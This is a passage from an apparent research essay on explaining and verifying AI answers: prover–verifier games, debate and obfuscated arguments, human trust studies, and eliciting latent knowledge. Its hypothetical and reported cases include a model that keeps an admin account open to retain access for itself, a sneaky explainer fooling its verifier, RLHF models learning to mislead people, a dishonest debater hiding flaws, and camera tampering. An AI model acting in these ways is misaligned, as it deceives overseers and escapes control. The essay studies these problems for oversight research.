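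Some of the manuscripts were too obscure to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Such a paper might contain a complete argument, but a reader who can't follow it can't tell whether it does.

### Checkers that can be fooled

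The second premise requires the checker to reject every bad argument. Lean comes close because it applies fixed rules to each step, though its own code may have bugs. A learned verifier gives a score based on patterns in its training data, so training an explainer against it rewards bad arguments that score well.

Kirchner and colleagues say that a perfectly robust verifier is unrealistic, whether the verifier is a model or a person. They note that a decade of work on defending image classifiers against deliberately misleading inputs had only limited success. Because their definition of soundness covers only provers from one model family, a verifier that meets it could still fail against a prover from outside that family.

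A small error rate can matter a lot. Let $a$ be the share of the solver's answers that are right, $c$ the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The probability that an accepted answer is right is then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{ac}{ac + (1-a)f}.$$

Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. These rates are invented for illustration.

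| Share of the solver's answers that are right | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 57% | 93% |
| 10% | 51% |

The 57% is the accuracy of Kim and Lee's solver. The verifier is quite useful with an ordinary solver on easy problems. On problems that the solver usually gets wrong, an accepted answer has little better than an even chance of being right, even if the verifier judges these problems just as well. In practice the chance would probably be lower, since harder problems are also harder to check. If $f$ is exactly 0, as with Lean, every accepted answer is right however bad the solver is, so the user can ignore provenance. The user of a learned verifier, where $f$ is above 0, also needs to know how reliable the solver is.

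### When being right is not enough

The third premise can fail even for a proof that is accepted as correct. Mathematicians believed that the Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the paper "is not written for humans" but could help the field after serious rewriting. Mathematicians want proofs partly for the methods they contain. A clearer explanation written later would meet that need without having to describe how the model found the proof.

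Credit for a proof does depend on how it was found. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. Checking the proof in Lean can't help settle this dispute, because the proof would be equally valid whether or not the allegation is true.

A correct answer is weak evidence that the next one will be correct. Suppose a user asks whether $n^2 + n + 41$ is prime when $n = 7$. The solver answers yes because the formula has given a prime in every case it has seen. The explainer then proves that the result, 97, is prime by showing that it has no divisor between 2 and 9. The proof is sound, but a reader can't tell from it that the solver relied on a pattern. That pattern holds for every $n$ from 0 to 39 and fails at 40, where the formula gives 1,681, or 41².

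A user who checks every answer would still be safe, since no valid proof exists that 1,681 is prime. But a user who checks only some answers and trusts the rest could be misled. Lean proofs accompanied 42% of October's main results, and someone might take that as a sign that the other 58% were sound, but the formalized results may have been the easier ones. Sutherland wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, which would give a better picture of its reliability than its successes do.

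Sometimes the reason for a decision is part of what makes it acceptable. Kirchner and colleagues compare legible outputs to the written opinions in which courts explain and support their decisions. But if a judge takes a bribe and then writes a legally sound opinion in favor of the person who paid, the ruling should not stand, even if an honest judge could have reached it. The same is true when a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode.

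### A proof, a medical recommendation and a plan

How faithful an explanation a user needs depends on what the checker can't verify, which differs a good deal between a proof, a medical recommendation and a plan of action.

| Output | What a sound explanation can establish | What may remain hidden | Faithfulness needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | The theorem is true | How the solver found it | Answer agreement |
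| Medical recommendation | There are good reasons for the treatment | Reasons against it, or improper influences | Trace fidelity for the reasons against; process faithfulness for the influences |
| Plan of action | The plan would achieve the stated goal | Other effects, and why the system chose this plan | Process faithfulness, unless the user can check all the effects that matter |

The explanation of a proof must establish the exact statement the solver claimed. If it does, and the checker is sound, a user who only wants to know whether the theorem is true needs nothing else. The theorem would still be true if the solver had a hidden aim or copied the idea from someone else.

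Suppose a model recommends a blood thinner for a patient with an irregular heartbeat. The explanation is that the condition raises the risk of stroke and the drug lowers it. A doctor can check that both claims are true, but they don't settle whether to prescribe the drug, because a reason against it could outweigh them. Perhaps the solver noted in its scratchpad that the patient's kidneys were failing, which affects the safe dose of some blood thinners, but didn't return to it. An explainer rewarded for being convincing might leave this out. The explanation therefore needs to include the reasons against the treatment that appear in the scratchpad, though it could safely omit repetitions and dead ends.

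Trace fidelity wouldn't help if the solver missed the kidney problem, so the doctor also has to read the patient's record. It also wouldn't reveal an influence that the scratchpad omitted, such as a bias towards one manufacturer's drug. Finding that would require process faithfulness or tests on the solver itself. The outcome isn't conclusive either, since a patient can have a stroke despite good treatment.

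A plan of action leaves more room for a hidden aim. Suppose a company asks a model to plan the move of its data to new servers. The plan keeps one administrator account open on the old system, and the explanation is that staff can then undo the move if something goes wrong. That reason is sensible, and every step may well help to complete the move, but the model may have included the account to keep access for itself. Many plans would achieve the company's goal, so showing that this one does doesn't explain why the model chose it.

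The company could add a requirement that no old account stays open after the move and check the plan against it. It would then not need to know why the model's plan kept the account open. This works for any effect that the company can specify and trace, and limits on what the model can access help in the same way. But it is difficult to list every effect that matters in advance. Writing the right theorem in Lean poses the same problem, though a theorem is usually a few lines long and a full description of what a company wants from its computer systems would be much longer. For effects that nobody thought to list, the company has to rely on the model's reasons for choosing the plan, and a convincing explanation is useful only if it reports those reasons truthfully.

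## Correct answers that have no short, checkable explanation

The case for an explainer assumes that it can always rewrite a good solution so that a weaker verifier can check it. That assumption seems safe for grade-school mathematics, where a solution is a few steps of arithmetic. But a solver may be right for reasons that nobody can put into words, or that are too long for anyone to check. The solver would still be accurate, but the explainer could not give the verifier anything useful to read.

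### Judgements that nobody can put into words

Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognizing a face. People do this easily but struggle to explain how they know whose face it is. A description such as "brown eyes and a narrow nose" would fit thousands of people.

Kulveit (2022), in *Limits to Legibility*, makes a similar point about expert skill, using the Go-playing program AlphaGo. One part of the program searches through possible sequences of moves, which it could show and any Go player could read. The other is a neural network that judges how promising a position is, based on a huge number of earlier games. Kulveit thinks the network's judgement matters more than the search, but it is extremely hard to explain.

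He also imagines a Go grandmaster who has to justify every move and play only the moves with the best justifications. The grandmaster would become a much weaker player, which is a hypothetical example of a legibility tax on a person.

If a separate explainer wrote the reasons, the grandmaster could play freely and the quality of play wouldn't suffer, but the reasons might still be poor. Kulveit points out that a program could search for a few continuations that happen to agree with the network's judgement and present those. They might convince a reader but give only a superficial idea of why the position was good. They would also be weak evidence, because a program could probably find a few favourable continuations even for a bad position.

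A weak explanation can also discredit a good judgement. In one of Kulveit's dialogues, someone feels that a productivity system won't help a certain person. When asked why, they cite research they saw discussed on Twitter, and they give up the view when told the studies are weak. But the feeling came from experience with about a hundred people, which the criticism didn't address. Similarly, when a verifier rejects a bad explanation, the answer may still be right for reasons the explanation doesn't contain.

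People can often check such answers without relying on an explanation. Fingerprints can confirm who someone is, and playing out the game gives some evidence about whether a move was good.

### What complexity theory offers

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, formalizes the idea that answers can be hard to find but easy to check. In the class of problems called NP, every "yes" answer has a short witness, which is evidence that the answer is correct. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes this as a game in which the prover may take exponential time to find the witness, but the verifier must check it in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

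The two-colour problem from Mehlhorn's slides has a short witness for either answer. With three colours, a valid colouring still proves a "yes", but nobody knows of a type of short witness that proves every "no", and most researchers believe none exists. So even an exactly defined problem can have correct answers with no short explanation.

Interactive proofs cover more problems by letting the verifier ask unpredictable questions. Suppose a colour-blind person has a red ball and a green ball that look the same to them. They show the balls to a friend, put them behind their back, either swap them or don't, then show them again and ask whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, the friend would have a one in two chance of guessing right each time, and a less than one in a million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row. The colour-blind person can therefore become convinced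 that the balls differ without seeing how they differ.

*State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, cites Adi Shamir's 1992 result that every problem in the class PSPACE has an interactive proof. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe it extends well beyond NP. But the theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, which no real solver has. It also requires the prover and verifier to exchange messages, whereas the explainer in Kim and Lee's game writes a single text and answers no questions.

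Neither kind of proof covers a judgement learned from data, because both need a definition of the right answer that the verifier can use in a calculation. In the colouring problem, the rule is that linked points have different colours, but there is no such rule for which photographs show Maria. In a version of the ball test, the verifier could show the solver photographs of people whose identities the verifier already knows. Passing would establish that the solver is good at recognizing faces, but the solver could still be wrong about the next photograph.

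Formal work on learned models has a similar limit. *Neural Interactive Proofs* describes a method from Goldwasser and colleagues for proving that a model is probably approximately correct, meaning it very likely has a low error rate on cases drawn from a given source. Kirchner and colleagues note that a verifier can learn from much less data by interacting with a prover, even an untrusted one. But a low error rate across many cases doesn't show whether a particular answer is wrong.

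### Obfuscated arguments

Some answers have a step-by-step argument, but it is too long for a person to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a computation that is short when written in steps an AI system can judge can be infeasibly long when written in steps a person can judge. For instance, if the human version needed the square of the number of steps, a 10,000-step computation would take 100 million steps.

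Debate is one proposed way to check such answers. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a human judge examines only the part of the argument that the systems end up disputing. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested the idea with human debaters on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they call the obfuscated-arguments problem.

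They illustrate it with prime factors, and a small number shows how it works. If 2,491 were prime, then dividing $2^{2490}$ by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is actually 2,414, so 2,491 isn't prime, although the test doesn't give its factors. Now suppose a dishonest debater insists that it is prime because it has no divisor in any of these five ranges:

- 2 to 9
- 10 to 19
- 20 to 29
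- 30 to 39
- 40 to 49

Anyone who trusts the remainder test knows that at least one of these five claims is false. The factors of a number this small, 47 and 53, are easy to find. But Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. Both debaters can know that it has factors without being able to say which range contains one. The honest debater can reply only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest argument. A judge who checks a few small ranges will almost certainly find only true claims.

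Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater might convince the judge that the proof behind the test is much easier to check than the search for factors. Their more general recipe is harder to answer. A dishonest debater defending a false claim $F$ picks a claim $A$ that is about 50% likely to be true, then asserts both $A$ and "if $A$, then $F$". Exactly one of these is false, but a debater who doesn't know whether $A$ is true can't tell which one. The dishonest debater can split each assertion again in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

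Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote less than half of an honest argument for each of two of their physics problems, and each already had about 30 points. The honest side could often win on the final steps only if the judge was at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

An explainer's verifier would face the same choice with any long explanation. If it accepts arguments in which nearly every step seems right, it will accept obfuscated ones, but if it rejects them, it will also reject correct answers. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust only arguments small enough for us to find a flaw by checking, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They think many important decisions have neither kind of support.

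### The reply from prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover splits its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly. Apart from a small reward at the start, the prover earns points only if it named the right direction, in proportion to the estimator's error.

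In the factor example, if an estimator can detect that one of the five claims is false, but not which one, it can give each an 80% chance of being true. If the prover can't identify the false claim either, it will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is wrong by only 0.2. If the prover obfuscates again by splitting that claim into five, the error falls to at most 0.04, so the prover gains very little from a flaw it can't locate.

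The same tactic can defeat honest arguments. An estimator can express a slight doubt about every step of a valid proof, and together these doubts can make the conclusion look unlikely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable. Suppose each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being changed, however those changes are combined. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\epsilon$,

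$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \leq \rho\,\epsilon.$$

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The conclusion that most studies favor the drug holds unless about a quarter of the favorable ones are wrong, so $\rho$ is 4. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps has a $\rho$ of 100. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two steps are ever wrong together, one of the steps is certain to be wrong.

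The protocol rejects a right answer if every argument for it is unstable, though its guarantee against wrong answers doesn't require stability. Rejecting a right answer is safer than accepting a wrong one, but it leaves the user without support for the right answer. Mathematical arguments often depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest combining the protocol with machine-checked proofs in Lean for mathematics.

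The result is also entirely theoretical. Three new co-authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version and fixed it by redefining stability in a revision dated July 2026. The theorem shows that a good enough estimator exists, but constructing it requires the true answers, so training might not find one. The guarantee holds on average over many questions. An honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and that ability doesn't help with a judgement that can't be split into parts.

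### Checked coverage

Checked coverage is the share of problems on which the system answers correctly and the verifier accepts its explanation. It equals accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers whose explanations the verifier accepts. It is more useful than accuracy alone, which doesn't show how many answers lack an acceptable explanation.

Suppose two systems attempt the same 100 problems (the figures here are invented). One is a solver with a separate explainer, and the other is a single model trained to be legible.

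| | Solver and explainer | Single legible model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 60 |
| Right answers accepted | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 2 | 2 |
| Right answers rejected | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 18 | 38 |
| Checked coverage | 60% | 60% |

If the solver was trained only for correctness, the legible model is 20 points less accurate than the solver, while the explainer system is just as accurate. But a user who relies only on accepted answers gets 60 right ones and two wrong ones from either system. The explainer system therefore gives more correct answers overall, but no more correct answers that have been checked.

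The verifier rejects only wrong answers from the legible model, but 20 of the 38 solver answers it rejects are correct.

A verifier could raise checked coverage to 80% by accepting every answer the solver produced, including all 20 wrong ones. Checked coverage is therefore meaningful only alongside the number of wrong answers accepted, so the example keeps that number at two for both systems.

Kim and Lee report accuracy, answer agreement and the verifier's average scores during training, but not the share of right answers that the verifier accepts. Their system's checked coverage could therefore be anywhere from zero to its accuracy of 56.9%. The closest published measure may be the one that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes for self-proving models, which is how often a model can convince a fixed verifier across a range of inputs. That verifier must be sound against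 every prover. But people write its rules by hand, which they can do only if they can define a valid proof.

### When the unsupported answers are worth having

The verifier rejected 20 right answers along with 18 wrong ones, and its decision doesn't help the user tell them apart. The right answers are still useful if the user has another way to test all 38. For example, a mechanic given 38 unexplained guesses about faulty parts can inspect each part and expect to find 20 faults. Explanations would add little, because the inspection shows whether each guess is right.

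Without another test, a user who acts on all 38 answers will act on 20 right ones and 18 wrong ones. The user benefits overall only if a wrong answer does less than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Acting on all of them might be acceptable for moves in a friendly game of Go, but not for recommendations of surgery.

*Limits to Legibility* suggests that people who rely on a judgement they can't explain should say what experience it comes from and how often it has been right. The same information would help users decide whether to trust a solver, but the record has to come from similar cases. The solver in the example is right 80% of the time overall but only 53% of the time when the verifier rejects its explanation, so quoting the overall figure after a rejection would mislead the user. In Kulveit's improved dialogue, the speaker says similar feelings had proved right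 in more than half of cases. That may not be much better than guessing, depending on how often such advice fails anyway.

### How far apart the three models can be

An explainer that can't follow the solver's reasoning will leave out steps or invent them, though it can still copy the right answer. But if it can follow all of the reasoning, it may be able to solve the problem itself, and then the separate solver adds little.

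The explainer can be somewhat weaker than the solver, because following a solution is often easier than finding it. A solver might try hundreds of substitutions before one simplifies an equation, while the explainer only has to check that this one works. If the scratchpad skips steps, the explainer has to find the missing ones itself, so it can't be as much weaker. A judgement like AlphaGo's evaluation of a position may have no steps to follow.

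Kim and Lee started the solver and explainer from the same Llama model, so their experiment doesn't show whether an explainer could explain the solutions of a much stronger solver. A useful test would be to give the explainer the problems without the scratchpads. If it solved nearly as many as the solver, a developer could probably use one model for both jobs.

A weaker verifier generally needs smaller steps, which make the explanation longer and give the verifier more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it accepts each correct step 99% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and it rejects the explanation if it rejects any step. It would accept a correct explanation of ten steps 90% of the time, but one of 100 steps only 37% of the time. Splitting the steps further helps only if the verifier becomes much more reliable on each smaller step.

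*Trust but Verify* (2026) studies dialogues between a prover and a verifier that are both language models. The usual guarantees hold only if the verifier can confirm valid answers and find errors before it reaches a limit on fatigue. A language model working near the limit of its ability may reject sound answers or miss flawed arguments, so the paper tests whether the verifier's verdicts are useful in practice instead of claiming formal guarantees.

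The gap in ability between prover and verifier may also explain why OpenAI's training was unstable with the smallest verifier, and why a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust. One sample from the run with the smallest verifier shows the prover working on the problem about the age of Shawna's father. The prover repeatedly writes that it will define "useful concepts", starts treating the ages as dollars, and ends by stating that someone paid 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too limited to check solutions at all.

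With the largest verifier, they suggest, a sneaky prover may find it easier to predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself.

Those results come from a game without a separate explainer. In the decoupled game, Kim and Lee briefly tried a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters, a third the size of their main one. They report only limited improvement in legibility and give no figures. A fuller experiment would vary the sizes of the solver, explainer and verifier separately and compare checked coverage while holding the rate of accepted wrong answers constant.

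## How people judge answers from explanations written afterwards

When a person checks an answer, an explanation may simply make them more willing to accept it, whether it is right or wrong. To tell whether explanations help, researchers have to measure both how often people accept right answers and how often they reject wrong ones.

### An experiment with hard exam questions

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured both in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They used DeepSeek-R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew the basic science but probably couldn't solve the problems. This makes them like the weak verifier an explainer is meant to help.

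Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the rest at random. Participants earned an extra 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full chain of thought
- the answer with a summary of that chain by GPT-4o-mini
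- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which another model, DeepSeek-V3, argued that it was correct
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which V3 gave reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might not.

V3 received the question and R1's answer but not the chain of thought, so its one-sided explanations were pure post-hoc rationalizations. The explainer in Kim and Lee's game works from a scratchpad, as GPT-4o-mini did, but it has to argue for the answer, as V3 did.

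| What participants saw | Judgements that were correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.8% | 60.9% | 47% |
| Reasoning summary | 56.2% | 64.6% | 48% |
| One-sided explanation | 58.3% | 75.0% | 42% |
| Full chain of thought | 60.4% | 76.0% | 45% |
| Two-sided explanation | 60.4% | 67.7% | 53% |

The last column follows from the other two. Half of the answers were right, so the accuracy $A$ is the average of the share of right answers accepted, $R$, and the share of wrong answers rejected, $W$. Therefore $W = 2A - R$. For the answer alone, this gives 2 × 53.8 − 60.9 = 46.7.

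Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so nobody did very well. People who read one-sided explanations accepted right answers about 14 percentage points more often than people who saw only the answer, but rejected wrong ones about 5 points less often. Readers of two-sided explanations did better on both right and wrong answers. Readers of the full chain of thought were as accurate overall as readers of two-sided explanations, but they accepted more answers, both right and wrong.

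Which kind of explanation is better depends on how often the solver is right. If it were right 90% of the time and people accepted and rejected answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would judge about 72% of answers correctly with one-sided explanations and 66% with two-sided ones, but 90% if they accepted everything. People would still accept slightly fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations, about 4.7 per 100 problems compared with 5.8, so two-sided explanations make most sense where a wrong answer would do serious harm.

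### How strong the evidence is

The differences come from few answers. The published percentages imply that people who saw only the answer accepted 110 of 192 answers, of which 58 were right and 52 wrong. People who read two-sided explanations also accepted 110 of 192, but 65 were right and 45 wrong. The whole improvement is therefore seven more right answers accepted and seven fewer wrong ones. (At eight judgements each, 192 means 24 participants, not 25. The paper's tables differ slightly from one another, apparently because they leave out different participants.)

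Palod and colleagues tested each of the other conditions against the two-sided explanations. Two of the results on judgement reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, a probability $p$ below 0.05 of seeing so large a difference by chance:

- The odds of a correct judgement were 0.72 times as high with the answer alone ($p = 0.032$).
- The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with one-sided explanations ($p = 0.017$).

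These figures come from statistical models that allow for differences between participants and between problems. A plain comparison of the counts gives $p$ of about 0.15 and 0.12, and the simpler intervals in the paper's appendix also include zero difference. The researchers ran 15 such tests and report no correction for the chance that some would look significant by luck. Two-sided explanations may well be better, but this study is too small to show that they are.

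The study also didn't test the difference between one-sided explanations and the answer alone. The difference in wrong answers accepted was about four or five in every hundred, which could easily be chance. So the study doesn't show that people catch fewer errors with a one-sided explanation than with none.

Palod and colleagues measure "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for one-sided explanations and 40.9% for two-sided ones. Yet they claim in the introduction that chains of thought and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust over that baseline. They attribute the high baseline to participants' limited knowledge, but they recruited the other groups in the same way. Explanations lowered false trust because they raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones, so describing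 one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative" seems too strong.

The results are less encouraging for people who could not solve the problem themselves, who most need an explanation. On problems that participants said they could not solve, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly with the answer alone, 51.2% with one-sided explanations, 56.7% with two-sided ones and 58.9% with the full chain of thought. These groups are smaller still, so the ranking is uncertain.

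The results on perceived helpfulness are statistically firmer. After each problem, the researchers asked participants whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the chains of thought. V3 wrote the one-sided explanations without access to R1's reasoning, so the explanations that participants most often found helpful could not have been based on how R1 reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about this difference between plausible and faithful explanations.

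Participants judged answers more accurately when they found the chain of thought unhelpful. They accepted only 35.6% of those answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. When they found the chain helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers, and only 55.8% of their judgements were correct. Perhaps a confused chain showed that R1 was struggling, in which case an explainer that tidied it up would remove a useful warning. But participants rated the chain after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

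### Other studies of reliance on explanations

Larger studies also find that explanations make people accept more answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had 1,626 people judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI system and unaided people were about equally accurate, so that each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

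On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the system alone 84%. People who saw the system's recommendation and its confidence reached 89%. Adding an explanation of the recommendation gave 88%, and no kind of explanation significantly improved on confidence alone in any of the tasks. For the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the book reviews, it improved accuracy by about 5% when the system was wrong, possibly because most people could spot those mistakes themselves.

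People wrote the explanations of the logic questions. One of the researchers adapted them from a test-preparation book and made up equally polished arguments for the wrong options, so bad writing is less likely to explain the results.

Palod and colleagues did not show participants the solver's confidence in any condition. That number alone might have helped them as much as an explanation did, so a future study should include it as a baseline.

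In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (a different group from Kim and Lee) gave 308 people yes-or-no and either-or factual questions with answers from an invented chatbot. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers got explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' overall accuracy |
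|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages the accuracies that Kim and colleagues report for right and wrong answers. These averages are low because they chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot. As in the exam study, explanations raised agreement with right answers more than with wrong ones. Links to sources were the only addition that made people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. A source gives the reader something to check outside the explanation, like the witness that a certifying program supplies with its answer.

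Some of the explanations also contained contradictions that revealed the error. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at only about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only three explanations had contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect those particular questions. Still, an explainer that learned to remove contradictions without correcting the answer would make errors harder to catch.

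Missing steps are harder to notice than contradictions. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one moral judgement each, with an image, a short scenario and a model's reasoning. The researchers had inserted errors into some of the reasoning and asked participants whether the reasoning they saw contained one. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of texts with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound texts, so some apparent detections were probably guesses.

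Wording the reasoning confidently made people less likely to report errors but left their stated trust almost unchanged. Park and colleagues also found that models were much worse at detecting missing steps than other errors. The library-books explanation has a missing step, because it lost its final addition during training. If the model verifier and the human reader tend to miss the same omissions, training against the verifier won't protect the reader from them. However, a missing step may be easier to notice in arithmetic than in moral judgements, which often have no agreed answer.

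### Persuading a reader and facing an opponent

An explainer rewarded only for persuading a fixed audience learns whatever works on that audience, including false arguments. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a related effect in models that wrote their own answers. RLHF, which rewards a model for outputs people are likely to approve of, made the models better at convincing people who had 3 to 10 minutes per answer, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

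The faithful explainer in the decoupled game is also rewarded for being convincing, but its verifier keeps learning from the sneaky explainer's tricks. A trick that works equally well for right and wrong answers should therefore stop earning reward. In practice, Kim and Lee's explainer acts more like a persuader than it should in theory, because their reward for wrong answers is flawed.

Human readers do not go through this training, so the verifier may learn to reject a trick that still fools people, or the explainer may learn a style that leads the verifier to accept an answer but means nothing to a person. The contractors' judgements improved in the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, which is encouraging, but the prover whose solutions they read had solved the problems itself. Kim and Lee did not test their explanations on people. So nobody has shown that training a separate explainer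 against a sneaky opponent helps human readers.

A direct test would use the same solver and scratchpads with two explainers, one trained to persuade a fixed verifier and the other trained in the game. It would need more people than the exam study had. Researchers would need about 390 judgements of wrong answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 54% to 44% in the share accepted. If each participant judged four wrong answers, that would take nearly 100 people per condition, and more if some people are consistently more trusting than others.

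### Giving the case against the answer

*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes remedies that make people weigh the evidence for themselves from those that tell them more about the AI system. A two-sided explanation is a remedy of the first kind. It changes the explainer's task from defending the solver's answer to helping the reader decide whether to accept it.

Earlier evidence for two-sided explanations is mixed. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) describes a fact-checking study with 80 people. Two-sided explanations reduced reliance on wrong explanations but did not make people significantly more accurate than a search engine did. Bansal and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between explaining one answer and explaining the two most likely answers.

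They also tried giving the second explanation only when the system's confidence was low. Under this rule, people saw explanations for both sides on 25 of the 50 reviews in each set, including seven of the eight the system got wrong. People became less inclined to agree with the system on these reviews, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting a recommendation only helps if the reader can then work out the right answer. This matters less for a verifier, who only has to decide whether to accept the answer.

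The quality of the case against the answer also matters. In one of Palod and colleagues' examples, R1 correctly gave an integral as $\pi^2/4 - 2$. V3 argued against this answer by saying that someone might misapply a symmetry rule, or make a sign error and get $\pi^2/4 + 2$, but it did not claim that R1 had made either mistake. An expert might take the lack of a specific objection as a sign that the answer is right, while a weaker reader might reject the answer because of the vague warnings.

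In the prover–verifier game, rewarding the explainer for a convincing text would no longer make sense if it had to argue both sides. One alternative is to reward it for bringing the verifier's score $v$ closer to the answer's correctness $c$:

$$R = -(v - c)^2$$

For a wrong answer, $c = 0$, so an explanation that lowered the score from 0.8 to 0.3 would raise the reward from −0.64 to −0.09. The training program already has labels for which answers are right, so it could calculate this reward. None of these studies trained an explainer this way. The explainer might also learn to signal whether an answer is right by writing a weak argument for one side, which would make the verifier's scores more accurate without giving it better reasons. This would work only if the explainer could distinguish the solver's right answers from its wrong ones.

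An explainer with the scratchpad could give more specific objections than V3, which had to generate its objections from the question and answer alone. It could report a doubt that the solver wrote down but never resolved, such as the note about the patient's failing kidneys.

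## Ways to make the explanation report what the solver did

An explainer that has the scratchpad could report the solver's doubts, but a reward for being convincing doesn't encourage this. In the blood thinner example, one explainer might include the note about the patient's kidneys and another might leave it out. A judge who sees only the two explanations can't tell which one followed the scratchpad, so if they look equally good, they get the same reward. If the note makes the recommendation look doubtful, the explainer that left it out gets a higher reward.

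### Why a judge's approval doesn't secure a true report

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called the general form of this the informed oversight problem. To reward an agent properly, an overseer has to find out everything the agent knows about how good its action is. Suppose someone asks a model for an original story, and it copies most of one from an obscure book. An overseer who has never seen the book will reward the copy as original.

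In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders describes Christiano's suggestion that the agent's reward be the overseer's rating of the action plus a measure of how informative the agent's explanation is. Saunders objects that a good explanation can lower the rating. If admitting the copying adds 2 points for informativeness but lowers the rating by 5, the agent gets a higher reward by not admitting it.

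*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its best-known form. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Under some plans, the diamond is stolen and the camera is tampered with so that it still shows the diamond. To predict that picture, the predictor has to predict the tampering, but the picture doesn't reveal the tampering.

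The obvious remedy is to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. People can supply the training answers only for cases they understand. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

- The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms.
- The human simulator looks at the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

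Let $z$ be the predictor's state and $o(z)$ the video it predicts. The translator's answer is $T(z)$ and the simulator's is $H(o(z))$. On every training case $T(z) = H(o(z))$, so both have the same training loss. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and nobody can label those cases. If the labelers make a mistake, training will favor the simulator, which copies the mistake.

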